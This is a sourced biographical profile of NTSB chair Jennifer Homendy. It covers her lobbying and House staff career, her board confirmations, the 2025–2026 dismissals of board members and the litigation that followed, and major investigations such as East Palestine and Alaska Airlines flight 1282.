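# Jennifer Homendy: career and safety priorities, from congressional transportation staff to NTSB chair

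## Work for industry, unions and Congress, 1994 to 2018

Jennifer Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent U.S. federal agency that investigates transportation accidents. She joined the board in August 2018 and has led it since August 2021. Before joining the board, she worked in Washington for 24 years, first for business groups, then for labor organizations, and from 2004 as a senior aide to Democrats in the House of Representatives.

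The board has five seats. The president nominates each member, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. The chair needs a separate confirmation and serves three years in that role, according to the NTSB. No more than three members may come from one party. Two seats have been empty since Vice Chairman Michael Graham's retirement, which the NTSB (2026) announced for October 2.

The NTSB's staff of more than 430 investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and significant accidents on rail, road, water and pipelines. The board's members then vote on a probable cause, the official finding of why the accident happened, and send nonbinding safety recommendations to regulators, companies and anyone else who could prevent a repeat. Homendy has said it does not trouble her that recipients can decline to follow them, because a regulator may have reasons to choose another fix.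 But Wilner (2024), in *NTSB's Top Cop*, a profile for the trade magazine Railway Age, counted almost 200 rail recommendations that regulators had not yet acted on or had answered in a way the NTSB found unacceptable. Congress can turn a recommendation into law, and for 14 years a large part of Homendy's job on its staff was helping it do so.

### Two business groups, then two labor organizations

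The Senate Commerce Committee's *Resume of the Honorable Jennifer L. Homendy*, which she filed in 2024, traces her career back to the National Federation of Independent Business, a lobby for small firms, where she worked from September 1994 to March 1996. Her job there was junior, and in a fuller account to the committee in 2021 she described researching issues, supporting three Senate lobbyists and organizing members' part in a 1995 White House conference on small business.

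She moved to the American Iron and Steel Institute, the steelmakers' trade association, as a legislative assistant and became manager of government relations within 17 months. There she worked on transportation, energy, the environment and "Buy America" rules, which require federally funded projects to use American-made materials.

Homendy moved from industry to labor in August 1997, when the Transportation Trades Department of the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of unions, hired her to represent transport workers before Congress and the executive branch. Wilner reports that the interviewers asked how somebody who had worked for a group opposed to minimum wage laws could now work for labor. She answered that knowing Republican arguments would help her shape labor's strategy. She continued to work on Buy America, which she had covered at the steel institute, and took on truck, rail and hazardous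 materials safety, nuclear waste shipments and wage protections on federally funded projects.

The Teamsters, the union best known for representing truck drivers, recruited Homendy in June 1999. She lobbied there for five years on transport safety and international trade, and held a security clearance as a labor representative on the president's trade advisory committee. By June 2004 she had spent about three years representing business and nearly seven representing labor. She had never worked as an accident investigator, engineer or pilot, and critics have since asked whether her background suits the NTSB.

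### Fourteen years on the House subcommittee

On June 21, 2004, Homendy became Democratic staff director of the House Subcommittee on Railroads, Pipelines, and Hazardous Materials. McMahon (2018) described the job as advising members of Congress on legislation in those fields. The job's power depended on which party controlled the House. When Democrats had the majority, from January 2007 to January 2011, their chairman decided which hearings to hold and which bills advanced, and the chairman's staff wrote the first draft. For the other ten or so years, Democrats were in the minority and could not set the agenda, but they could negotiate over the Republicans' drafts, offer amendments, write to agencies and publish their own reports.

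Her résumé names eight laws from these years.

| Year | Law | Main changes | House Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Norman Y. Mineta Research and Special Programs Improvement Act | Created the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) | Minority |
| 2005 | SAFETEA-LU | Renewed highway and transit funding and the hazardous materials program | Minority |
| 2006 | PIPES Act | Required automatic shutoff devices on new gas lines to single-family homes | Minority |
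| 2008 | Rail Safety Improvement Act | Mandated positive train control; limited crew hours; tightened training; extended drug testing to track workers | Majority |
| 2008 | Passenger Rail Investment and Improvement Act | Provided for performance standards for Amtrak trains on freight railroads' tracks | Majority |
| 2011 | Pipeline Safety, Regulatory Certainty, and Job Creation Act | Extended the gas-line devices to other buildings; raised maximum fines | Minority |
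| 2015 | FAST Act | Renewed highway, transit and Amtrak funding; toughened tank cars for flammable liquids | Minority |
| 2016 | PIPES Act of 2016 | Let PHMSA issue emergency orders; brought in federal standards for underground gas storage | Minority |

Homendy writes that she "drafted, negotiated, and guided" all of them, but her role almost certainly differed from one to another. The 2004 act passed within six months of her arrival, when her party was in the minority. The two highway bills were very large, and her subcommittee handled only part of each.

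Her role in some of the laws is better documented. Wilner reports that three senior Democrats, Jim Oberstar, Nick Rahall and Peter DeFazio, gave her the freedom to draft the 2008 rail acts and help negotiate them. Wilner plainly admires her, but the account is specific about who delegated the work. The United Transportation Union made her an honorary member in 2007 for "immeasurable assistance in support of railroad workers and their welfare". The honor is decent evidence that she had influence and that the union thought she sympathized with railroad workers.

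At a May 2018 hearing of the Senate Commerce Committee, Homendy called herself one of the lead negotiators of the 2006 pipeline act (*Nominations to the Amtrak Board of Directors, the National Transportation Safety Board*, 2024). The claim is her own, but the committee had handled the Senate's side of pipeline legislation and was in a position to know, so inventing the role would have been risky.

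In the same testimony, *Statement of the Honorable Jennifer Homendy*, Homendy (2021) said she had put longstanding NTSB recommendations into legislation throughout her House years. One example was the requirement for excess flow valves, cheap devices that close when gas rushes through a line too fast. In 1998 gas leaked from a service line into a new house in South Riding, Virginia, where a family was spending its first night. The water heater's pilot light ignited the gas, and the explosion killed the mother. NTSB investigators concluded that an excess flow valve would have prevented the explosion. The agency had by then been pressing for such valves for nearly 30 years, and the 2006 act required them.

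### Positive train control, from mandate to completion

Positive train control (PTC) is the largest item on the list, and its history shows that passing a law settles little by itself. On most lines, a computer in the locomotive uses satellite positioning to locate the train on a stored map of the track. It receives radio updates on the signals and switches ahead, the point beyond which the train may not go, and any temporary speed limit. It also continually recalculates the train's stopping distance. If the train is about to break a limit, the system warns the engineer, then applies the brakes if the engineer does nothing.

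Homendy told senators in the NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019) that PTC guards against collisions between trains, derailments from excess speed, trains entering track work zones, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position. It does not protect against broken rails or overheated wheel bearings.

Two trains collided at Darien, Connecticut, in August 1969. The crash killed four people and injured 43, according to METRO Magazine's *NTSB to railroads* (2019). NTSB investigators came to regard it as the first of a long series of accidents that automatic train control would have prevented. For decades, the agency asked railroads to install such systems, but they did not.

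Homendy had been in the House job for less than seven months when one of these accidents happened at Graniteville, South Carolina. She described it in a June 2026 speech, the NTSB's *The Royal Aeronautical Society Washington Branch*. At 2:39 a.m. on January 6, 2005, a freight train traveling at about 47 mph reached a switch that an earlier crew had forgotten to reset. The train was diverted onto a siding and hit a parked train, and a punctured tank car released chlorine over the town. Nine people died, including the engineer, Chris Seeling, and another 554 went to the hospital with breathing trouble. Seeling's parents later visited Homendy at the committee.

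The House passed its rail safety bill, which included a train control requirement, in October 2007. The Senate had its own version, and the two had not been reconciled when a Metrolink commuter train ran a red signal at Chatsworth, California, on September 12, 2008, and hit a freight train head-on. The commuter train's engineer had been texting, and 25 people died. Congress finished the bill within weeks, and President George W. Bush signed it in October. The crash helps explain how quickly the bill passed, but the train control requirement predated it, which fits Wilner's account of Homendy working on the bills by 2007.

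The act gave railroads until the end of 2015 to comply. According to METRO Magazine, it covered main lines with regular intercity or commuter passenger trains, and the largest railroads' main lines carrying materials that are toxic to inhale. Chatsworth is an example of the first category and Graniteville of the second.

The railroads had a sound case against the timetable, and arguably against the mandate. In 2008, no system was ready for the whole national network. Railroads constantly run locomotives on one another's tracks, so each company's equipment had to work with all the others'. They also needed radio spectrum, permission for thousands of antennas, and software that nobody had yet proved in service. The industry expected to spend more than $10 billion. The Federal Railroad Administration, which had to write the rule, estimated that the costs would exceed the safety benefits by about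 twenty to one.

The NTSB (2021) lists 154 preventable accidents between 1969 and 2019, or about three a year, which does not really overturn that arithmetic. Supporters of the mandate argued instead that these crashes had a known remedy, that any of them could be as bad as Graniteville, and that railroads had declined for nearly forty years to adopt the remedy voluntarily. The mandate is expensive by the regulator's way of pricing a life, but Congress did not decide on that basis.

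By 2015 most railroads were far from finished, and some warned that they would stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals rather than operate illegally. Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had met certain milestones. Accidents continued in the meantime. In spring 2018, Sumwalt (2018), then the NTSB's chairman, urged Congress to hold the industry to that year's deadline, citing an Amtrak derailment at DuPont, Washington, and a collision near Cayce, South Carolina, both still under investigation. At Homendy's confirmation hearing that May, Senator John Thune, the committee's Republican chairman, warned railroads not to count on any extension beyond what the 2015 law allowed.

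They got none, and they met the final deadline of December 31, 2020. Two weeks later the NTSB closed its outstanding requests to three railroads. One of these requests dated from a 1996 collision at Silver Spring, Maryland, that killed eleven people. Homendy, by then a board member, chaired a public discussion of the fifty-year campaign with Sumwalt and three earlier chairs. Fortune (2023) later reported her saying that PTC was clearly helping, but "we haven't achieved zero deaths on our railroads." The railroads' trade group replied that its members were still improving the system.

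### The Enbridge and PHMSA inquiries

Homendy also claims to have "spearheaded" two committee investigations, both during the years of Democratic control. In September 2009 the full committee held a hearing on whether PHMSA, the agency that the 2004 act had created, was doing its job. Committee staff and the Transportation Department's inspector general found that PHMSA had not properly checked applicants' safety records before granting special permits, which let companies depart from the normal rules for shipping dangerous goods. The agency responded with a plan to review the permits.

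The second inquiry followed the rupture of an Enbridge oil pipeline near Marshall, Michigan, in July 2010. More than 800,000 gallons of crude escaped into a creek and the Kalamazoo River. Staff in the company's control room failed to recognize the break for 17 hours, and the NTSB later found that operators restarted the line twice during that time. Homendy told the Senate Commerce Committee in 2018 that she had gone to Michigan and met residents of a mobile home park in Battle Creek.

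She writes that these investigations "led to major safety improvements" but doesn't list them. The most likely candidate is the 2011 pipeline act, which raised the maximum fines and addressed leak detection and shutoff valves. But a gas explosion in San Bruno, California, killed eight people in September 2010, six weeks after Marshall, and the NTSB was investigating both accidents, so no one could cleanly separate the committee's influence on the law from that of the accidents and the NTSB's investigations. The NTSB's 2018 biography of Homendy, preserved in ProPublica's *Jennifer L. Homendy*, repeats that she led both committee investigations, but it is weak corroboration because the agency wrote it to welcome her as a new member.

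### The drug-testing review

Her last large project, done while Democrats were in the minority, was the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee Democratic staff's *DOT Faces Significant Gaps in Outdated Drug Testing Program* (2018). DeFazio, by then the committee's senior Democrat, ordered it in August 2017, according to Land Line's *DeFazio releases report on DOT's drug testing program*. The report names no individual author, and the claim that Homendy led the work comes from her résumé and the NTSB biography.

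In April 2016, an Amtrak train hit a backhoe at Chester, Pennsylvania, killing two track workers. Both workers had drugs in their systems, and the train's engineer tested positive for marijuana. Federal rules at the time exempted track workers from random drug testing. The NTSB had asked for wider testing since 1988, and section 412 of the 2008 rail safety act, which Homendy helped write, had ordered it. As with train control, implementation was slow. The regulator took eight years to issue the rule, which took effect in June 2017.

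Staff interviewed regulators, inspectors general, companies and unions, and concluded that the Transportation Department ran its testing program effectively but left out workers who clearly should have been covered. Railroads, unlike airlines and transit systems, did not have to test their mechanics. At one railroad, only 46 of about 400 yardmasters, who direct train movements in rail yards, were subject to testing. Workers in Canada who controlled pipelines running into the United States faced no random tests.

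The report's evidence that drug use had risen is weaker. DeFazio's office announced the findings in the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee Democrats' *DeFazio Releases Report Showing Serious Gaps in DOT's Drug and Alcohol Testing* (2018), under a line stating that drug use among transportation workers had "significantly increased since 2006". Positive tests and refusals did rise, from 14,938 in 2006 to 26,400 in 2016, but the number of tests nearly doubled in that time, as the staff acknowledged in a footnote. The rate therefore fell slightly, from about 1.5 percent to 1.4. Between 2007 and 2016, random-test rates rose in pipelines and public transit, stayed flat in aviation, and fell in trucking, rail and shipping, although most had been rising again since about 2012. The announcement overstated the increase, but the case for closing the testing gaps did not depend on it.

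Staff made 15 recommendations, including that the department publish positive test rates every year. The department had told them the figures were not readily available, whereas Amtrak produced its own within days. The GAO, Congress's audit office, reports that later in 2018 Congress required the department to post aggregate test results online. The timing suggests a connection, but the GAO does not credit the staff report. According to FreightWaves' *FMCSA drug testing program in DOT crosshairs*, the opioid law signed that October also called for a progress report from regulators on a national database of truck drivers' violations, another item on the staff's list. By then Homendy had moved to the NTSB, which she joined the day after leaving the House on August 19, 2018.

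## Appointment to the board, the chair and a second term

Homendy joined the NTSB to replace a member who had left early. The Senate confirms such replacements only for the rest of the five-year term, which in her case was about sixteen months. Donald Trump, a Republican president, nominated her. No party may hold more than three seats, so every president has to nominate some members from the other party, and by custom that party's Senate leader suggests the names.

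The board's statute also requires at least three members to have technical standing and knowledge in accident reconstruction, safety engineering, human factors, transportation safety or transportation regulation. Three members make a quorum, without which the board cannot vote on a major report. Members whose terms have expired may stay until a successor arrives. The president picks the vice chairman without a Senate vote.

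### Four confirmations

The Senate confirmed Homendy on two occasions under Trump and two under President Joe Biden.

| Senate confirmation | President | Post | Vote | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 25, 2018 | Trump | Member (partial term) | Unanimous | To December 31, 2019 |
| August 2019 | Trump | Member (full term) | Unanimous | To December 31, 2024 |
| August 2021 | Biden | Chair | Voice vote | Three years |
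| May 14, 2024 | Biden | Member and chair | Unanimous | Board seat to December 31, 2029; chair to 2027 |

Homendy gave the 2018 date in a 2021 questionnaire for the Senate Commerce Committee. In 2024 she had a hearing on April 10 and the committee approved her unanimously on May 1, according to its *Senate Confirms Jennifer Homendy for Another Term as NTSB Chair*. "Unanimous" slightly overstates these votes. The Senate usually approves uncontested nominees by voice vote, without counting names, so the word means that nobody objected, not that a hundred senators voted yes, though any senator could have asked for a recorded vote.

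### On scene: the Conception and Calabasas

According to her résumé, Homendy had "led" the NTSB's Go Team, the group that travels to an accident, on nine investigations by 2021. However, a career investigator-in-charge runs the technical work, while the on-scene board member briefs reporters, meets elected officials and talks to the families. Months later, that member votes on the probable cause with the rest of the board. In her 2024 statement to senators, Homendy called talking to the families "my most important duty" and listed 16 trips as the on-scene member.

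Early on September 2, 2019, the dive boat Conception caught fire at anchor off Santa Cruz Island, California. Thirty-three passengers and one crew member were sleeping in a bunkroom below deck, and all 34 died. Five other crew members escaped. While there, Homendy toured a sister vessel and told reporters how hard it was to reach the emergency hatch.

The hatch became central to the investigation. The bunkroom's two exits, a stairway and the hatch, both led up into the same compartment, which was on fire. Nobody was doing the roving night patrol that the boat's certificate required, so the fire grew unseen. Investigators never established what started it, because so much of the boat burned and sank.

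In October 2020 the board found that the probable cause of the fire, which killed 34 people, was the failure of the boat's owner, Truth Aquatics, to oversee its boats and crews. It also blamed the lack of a Coast Guard rule requiring smoke detectors in all sleeping areas. The board asked for linked detectors and for exits that lead to different places. Congress then ordered the Coast Guard to write new fire safety rules for small passenger vessels, and the Coast Guard issued an interim version in December 2021.

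Homendy came under much more scrutiny as the on-scene board member after the Calabasas helicopter crash. On January 26, 2020, a charter helicopter carrying the basketball player Kobe Bryant, his daughter and six other passengers flew into a hillside in fog northwest of Los Angeles, killing all eight and the pilot. At her briefings, Homendy pointed out that the helicopter had no terrain awareness and warning system, which alerts a pilot who is getting too close to the ground. She said the system could have given the pilot useful information. The NTSB had asked the FAA years earlier to require such equipment on larger passenger helicopters, but the FAA had required it only on air ambulances.

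In February 2021, the board determined that the probable cause was the pilot's continuing to fly by sight into cloud, where he lost his bearings. Without a visible horizon, the inner ear is a poor guide to whether an aircraft is turning, climbing or descending. He told a controller that he was climbing to 4,000 feet while the helicopter was descending in a left turn. The board added that he had probably put pressure on himself to finish the trip, and that the operator, Island Express, had not properly reviewed its safety processes. The probable cause did not include the missing warning system.

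Homendy had not said that the system would have prevented the crash, and the old recommendation was on record. But millions of people heard about the equipment in the first week, and far fewer heard the finding a year later. Any member who speaks for the agency before the analysis is done runs this risk, and the risk is greater if the member is also an advocate. The board renewed its calls for crash-resistant recorders, which the helicopter also lacked, and for formal safety management systems at charter operators. The FAA required those management systems in 2024.

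### Three challenges and the numbers since

By law the chair is the NTSB's chief executive. In the 2021 questionnaire, Homendy conceded that she had never managed a large organization, and offered her years of overseeing other agencies' budgets and management as a partial substitute. She named the three biggest challenges facing the NTSB. The first was recruiting and keeping a diverse workforce. The second was that the agency was finishing reports late and, citing "limited resources", was not investigating every accident the law required it to. The third was improving its dealings with employees and outside groups after the pandemic.

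In her April 2024 statement, Homendy assessed her own progress on these goals. The NTSB hired seven people in 2017 and 71 in 2023, but this comparison makes her record look better because it starts four years before she became chair. A fairer baseline is the nearly 60 vacancies she says she found in 2021. By spring 2024 the agency had 430 employees, and it has only slightly more now. She called the increases modest, which is accurate given that the agency handles 2,200 domestic cases a year, or about five for every employee, including lawyers and accountants.

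The backlog reduction is the stronger result. At the backlog's peak, the NTSB had 442 investigative reports more than two years old, and Homendy reported that it had none by the end of September 2023. The average age of an open report fell from 388 days in 2021 to 296 in March 2024. These improvements partly overlap, because closing the oldest cases lowers the average age of open reports. Neither figure measures the quality of the reports. She attributed the progress to a new data program that showed managers where cases were getting stuck, which is plausible.

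Homendy gave no figure for the accidents that the NTSB was legally required to investigate but did not. She brought staff back to the office in February 2022, which she said was six months to a year before most federal agencies, and met with outside groups in every mode of transport. It is hard to say how much either improved safety.

These numbers all come from the NTSB itself. The closest thing to an outside assessment came from Congress, which reauthorized the agency for five years in the aviation act that Biden signed two days after Homendy's 2024 confirmation. Senator Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who then chaired the Commerce Committee, said the act provided "new tools and resources". That suggests confidence in the agency, but a vote on a large aviation bill doesn't verify the agency's figures, and few senators would have based their votes on report backlogs.

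### The objection to her background

Nearly all of the case against Homendy as chair can be made from her own filings. Her bachelor's degree is in the humanities. When Biden nominated her to lead the agency, she had no engineering degree, no pilot's license and less than three years on the board. Colleagues have had more obvious credentials. The NTSB describes Michael Graham, until recently its vice chairman, as a former F/A-18 pilot and the top safety official at the aircraft maker Textron Aviation.

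The objection also concerns her politics. She had spent years working for House Democrats, and she told the Senate Commerce Committee that she volunteered on the Biden-Harris campaign's policy committee from June to November 2020, while she was a sitting board member, and gave Biden's campaign about $816. Biden nominated her as chair the following year. Federal law generally allows presidential appointees to volunteer and donate off duty. But a more cautious member might have stayed out of the campaign, because the NTSB depends on people believing that its findings have nothing to do with politics.

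Career investigators, engineers and human-performance specialists gather the evidence and draft the report, and each board member then has one vote on it. Because members don't analyze wreckage themselves, the lack of technical training is not disqualifying. But they can change the draft, including the probable cause, so they need to know enough to tell a good amendment from a bad one.

Homendy has done some training to close the gap. By 2021 she had completed pilot ground school, which covers the theory of flying, and trained as a hazardous materials responder. She was also studying for a master's degree in transportation safety administration at Clemson University, which she expected to finish in 2022. The statute counts knowledge of transportation safety and regulation as well as engineering, and Homendy can reasonably claim to know both safety and regulation after 14 years of writing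 rail and pipeline law.

Homendy's route from congressional staff to the board is not unusual. Deborah Hersman, who chaired the board from 2009 to 2014, came from the Senate Commerce Committee's staff. Thomas Chapman, who now serves with Homendy, was minority counsel to a Senate aviation subcommittee for six years, according to the NTSB. The Senate has long accepted congressional experience in board members, under both parties. Todd Inman, a Republican who joined in 2024, had been an insurance agent and worked in an insurer's special investigations unit, METRO Magazine reported.

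The charge that she is partisan is harder to reconcile with the Senate's votes. Republicans controlled the Senate when it first confirmed her, and in 2024, after she had led the board for three years, no Republican tried to block another term. By then, senators of both parties had seen how she handled the East Palestine derailment and the Boeing door-plug accident. The lack of opposition doesn't prove that she is impartial, but if she had used investigations to help Democrats, at least one senator would presumably have asked for a roll call.

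### Two dismissals

Alvin Brown, a Democrat and former mayor of Jacksonville, Florida, joined the board in 2024 and became vice chairman. On May 5, 2025, a White House personnel official sent him a short email dismissing him immediately. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*, the email gave no grounds, although the statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The White House later cited performance as the reason, according to *Black men who were fired from key transportation boards accuse Trump*, an Associated Press story carried by AM 920 The Answer.

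Brown sued in June 2025 and named Homendy as a defendant alongside Trump and the NTSB. Democracy Forward's *Brown v Trump amended complaint* (2025), which the legal group filed on his behalf, describes the removal as "carried out by" the chair and the agency. Plaintiffs in such cases commonly sue the head of the agency, who would have to let a reinstated official return to work, so naming Homendy doesn't show that she wanted Brown removed.

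The December complaint also alleged race discrimination. Brown, the board's only Black member, was the only Democrat Trump had dismissed from it. Two white Democrats, Homendy and Chapman, stayed. Brown and Robert Primus, whom Trump had fired from the board responsible for the economic regulation of railroads, argued that Trump had removed roughly three-quarters of the Black members of independent agency boards and about a quarter of the white ones. The Justice Department replied that this evidence was circumstantial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fired Black Board Members Push for Constitutional Accountability*.

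Inman's dismissal, on March 6, 2026, was different. His term was due to end in late 2027, and he belonged to the president's party. He said he had received no explanation. The White House then accused him of drinking on the job, harassing staff, misusing government resources and missing at least half of the NTSB's meetings. Inman denied all of it and called the firing "a political hit job", as Funk (2026) reported in *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a ‘political hit job’*. He promised to defend his reputation "through all legal means possible".

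If true, those charges would probably have met the old legal standard. But the White House made them through a spokesman rather than in a proceeding where Inman could answer the evidence. An outsider has no good way to judge between the two accounts.

### The courts and the replacement

Brown's strongest legal argument was that the NTSB is barely an executive agency. It writes no safety rules and cannot fine an airline or order a railroad to do anything. Democracy Forward argued in an August 2025 brief that Congress may protect the members of expert boards that lack substantial executive power. The NTSB does have some power, however, which weakens the argument. For example, it can subpoena evidence and hear appeals from pilots who have lost their licenses.

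The Supreme Court undercut the argument on June 29, 2026, when it upheld the president's power to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission in *Trump v. Slaughter* (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). According to Labor Relations Update, the vote was 6–3, and the majority overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected members of independent commissions.

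Judge Dabney Friedrich, a Trump appointee, applied that ruling to the NTSB on October 31. She held that the board's members exercise executive power, so Congress cannot shield them from removal. She also rejected the discrimination claim because the firing was neutral on its face, but she dismissed it without prejudice, so Brown can bring it again. The docket showed no appeal as of mid-November.

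By then John DeLeeuw, an American Airlines executive with 19,000 flight hours, had Brown's seat. Trump nominated him in January 2026, and the Senate confirmed him on February 25, according to VAI (2026), a helicopter trade group. The vote was 50–45, with all the yes votes from Republicans, according to Aviation Week's *Senate Confirms DeLeeuw For NTSB Seat*. Cantwell told the Senate that her objection was "not necessarily about Mr. DeLeeuw's qualifications" but about filling a seat while its former occupant was still in court, AIN (2026) reported. Brown challenged the appointment in April, and Friedrich dismissed that case too, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Deleeuw*.

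### A board of three

Inman had left the board by the time DeLeeuw was sworn in on March 16, so it had four members. In April, Trump made Graham vice chairman for three years (NTSB, 2026). Graham's retirement in October reduced the board to three, as Ryan (2026) had predicted in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*. The remaining members are Homendy and Chapman, both Democrats, and DeLeeuw, a Republican.

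The board has worked with three members before, between December 2023 and the arrival of Brown and Inman the following spring. But three is the minimum for a quorum, so one more departure would stop the board from voting on major accidents, and a long illness could too. DeLeeuw's term expires on December 31, 2026, although he may stay on until a successor arrives.

Homendy no longer has a dependable legal defense against removal. A trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, but *Slaughter* does, and Friedrich's reasoning does not distinguish the chair from other members. Justice Department lawyers filed the successful motion to dismiss in Homendy's name as well as Trump's, but this was a matter of court procedure and is not evidence of her own opinion.

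Her remaining protection is mostly practical, because the board would lose its quorum if Trump fired her today. That protection would shrink as he filled the empty seats. He could add two Republicans without breaking the party limit, and a five-member board could keep voting without her.

Some evidence also suggests that the White House is not simply clearing out Democrats. Trump nominated Homendy twice in his first term, and Chapman (2026) noted in *Statement of Thomas B. Chapman* at a June hearing that Trump has nominated him for a full second term. The two members Trump fired came from different parties. That is mildly reassuring for Homendy, but it also makes it hard for any member to know what would get them dismissed.

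This matters because the board often has to criticize the government. An investigation may find, for example, that the FAA, which is part of the president's administration, let a known hazard continue. Under the old rule, a president could not lawfully fire members for voting for such a finding. Defenders of the new rule argue that officials who use federal power should be accountable to someone the voters chose, and that a president who fired crash investigators over an unwelcome report would suffer politically. That may be true, but even without any firings, a member could still soften a report's wording to stay out of trouble, and the public would be unlikely to find out.

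Homendy's three-year term as chair ends in 2027. Trump can then nominate someone else as chair without dismissing her, and her seat on the board runs for more than two years after that.

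## Rail and aviation priorities, and the resistance to them

Homendy believes that nearly every fatal transportation accident is preventable, usually with a fix that someone has already proposed. Wilner reports that when Homendy was asked whether the country could reach zero transportation deaths, she answered "damn right, it's possible". She does not accept human error as a full explanation of an accident, because regulators, suppliers and managers could usually have made the error harmless. She believes everyone who could have prevented an accident has a duty to prevent the next one.

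She also thinks regulators leave too much undone, though her own figures show a better record than her speeches suggest. In March 2024, Homendy told the Senate Commerce Committee that the NTSB had more than a thousand open recommendations (Homendy, 2024, *National Transportation Safety Board Investigations Report*). Over the previous two years it had issued 159 and closed 261. Recipients had acted acceptably on 80 percent of the closed ones, excluding those the NTSB had reconsidered, replaced or found no longer applicable. That is a good rate, but it somewhat overstates regulators' compliance, since a recommendation that an agency resists can stay open for decades without being counted.

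Regulators have a serious general argument for not adopting every NTSB recommendation. The NTSB can recommend a fix without showing that it is worth the money, but the FAA normally has to estimate a rule's costs and benefits, take public comment and be ready to defend the result in court. An agency that adopted every recommendation could save fewer lives than one that chose the best of them. This argument is much weaker when the regulator has never studied the hazard, or has the data and does nothing with it.

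### East Palestine

On the evening of February 3, 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, near the Pennsylvania border, after a wheel bearing on a hopper car overheated and failed. Thirty-eight cars left the track, 11 of them carrying hazardous materials, and some caught fire, according to Progressive Railroading's *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing*.

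Three trackside detectors had measured the bearing at 38°F, then 103°F, then 253°F above the temperature of the surrounding air. Norfolk Southern required crews to stop for an inspection at 170°F, so only the third reading triggered an alarm, and by then the train was in East Palestine. The last two detectors were about 20 miles apart. No federal rule set the spacing or the alarm temperature.

Five of the derailed tank cars held vinyl chloride, a flammable, cancer-causing gas used to make PVC plastic and shipped as a liquid under pressure. Its molecules can link into long chains, a reaction called polymerization, which gives off heat. In a closed tank, the heat speeds up the reaction and raises the pressure, and the tank may burst. Norfolk Southern's contractors told the local fire chief, who was in command, that they feared this was happening. He had 13 minutes to decide whether to let them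 drain and burn the chemical. He approved, and on February 6 the contractors blew holes in all five cars, drained the vinyl chloride into trenches and burned it, sending a black cloud over the town.

Homendy told senators in March 2024 that the burn had been unnecessary, and the full board agreed that June. She said polymerization would have required a rapidly rising temperature and some source of oxygen in the tank, and investigators found neither. The hottest car for which responders had readings peaked at 138°F and had cooled to 126°F before the burn. Staff from Oxy Vinyls, which made the chemical, had told the contractors that they did not believe it was polymerizing, but nobody passed that opinion on to the fire chief.

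Norfolk Southern and its contractors replied that they had faced a possible explosion with poor information. A relief valve on one car had vented violently for more than an hour and then stopped, possibly because solid plastic was blocking it. Fire and wreckage made most of the cars hard to measure, and the contractors did not trust a few readings taken from outside an insulated tank. In its own safety sheet, Oxy Vinyls warned that a fire could cause polymerization. The railroad also noted that the fire chief, not the company, had made the decision, and that nobody died.

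The dispute over the burn is mostly about facts, and the board has the better evidence. The falling temperature readings were available before the burn, so the board's finding doesn't rest on hindsight alone. The contractors' fear was understandable on the first night but much harder to justify by the third day. Even if they were right to distrust the readings, they had no good reason to keep the manufacturer's dissent from the man who had to decide. The absence of deaths is weak support for the burn because, on the board's account, nobody would have died without it either.

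The argument over legislation is about cost and how far Congress should direct the railroads. Senators Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, and JD Vance, a Republican, both of Ohio, introduced a Railway Safety Act within weeks of the East Palestine derailment. It would have set standards for bearing detectors, raised fines, retired weaker tank cars sooner and required at least two crew members on most freight trains. The Commerce Committee approved a version in May 2023, but the bill expired when that Congress ended at the start of 2025.

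The railroads' best objection was that a two-person crew minimum would have changed nothing at East Palestine, where the train had three people aboard. Homendy lent this some support when she told Wilner that the NTSB had no position on crew size and had asked the Federal Railroad Administration to collect data. The objection does not apply to the detector standards, which responded directly to the accident. The big railroads voluntarily promised to add about a thousand detectors, a real improvement but one they would be free to reverse.

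The bill has since gained an unlikely supporter in the Trump administration, in which Vance is vice president. In July 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked the Senate to attach it to a highway bill, according to Ogozalek and Marquette's *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language* (2026). Senator Shelley Moore Capito, the West Virginia Republican whose committee handles highways, leaned against adding it to a short-term extension. By the fall, free-market groups had written a letter opposing it, according to Progressive Railroading's *Free market coalition authors letter against Railway Safety Act*. The News and Sentinel, a newspaper in Capito's state, supported the bill in *Bipartisan rail safety bill must not be ignored* (2026), complaining that politicians had "sat on their hands" since the derailment.

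### Alaska Airlines flight 1282

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening where some airlines install an extra exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The two seats beside the hole happened to be empty. The loss of pressure would have been far more dangerous at cruising altitude.

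Four bolts are supposed to stop the plug from sliding upward off the fittings that hold it in place. Investigators found that all four were missing when the plane left Boeing's factory. In September 2023, workers had opened the plug so a supplier's crew could repair damaged rivets nearby. Someone closed it without reinstalling the bolts, and nobody made the record that should have prompted an inspection. The plug then crept upward over 154 flights until it came off.

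Homendy's dispute with Boeing began over who had opened and closed the door plug. At the March 2024 Senate hearing, she said that after two months Boeing had not given investigators the records or the names of the 25 people on the door team. Boeing answered that it had supplied some names early on, including those of door specialists, and had provided the full list after a recent request. It also said that if nobody had documented the plug's removal, there would be no records to share. A week later, Homendy wrote to the committee that Boeing still could not identify the workers who had done the work, and that the factory had recorded over its security video.

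Boeing was right that it could not hand over a record that did not exist. Its position on the names was weaker, since investigators should not have had to wait two months for a list of one team. Homendy said she wanted the names to learn how the factory worked, not to punish anyone. She reasonably worried that a public dispute might scare employees away from talking to investigators, though her own testimony had helped make the dispute public.

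The next clash was over the NTSB's authority. Companies that take part in NTSB investigations as "parties" get early access to evidence on condition that they keep it confidential. In June 2024 a Boeing executive discussed unreleased details with reporters and speculated about the cause. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to investigative information, and Boeing apologized.

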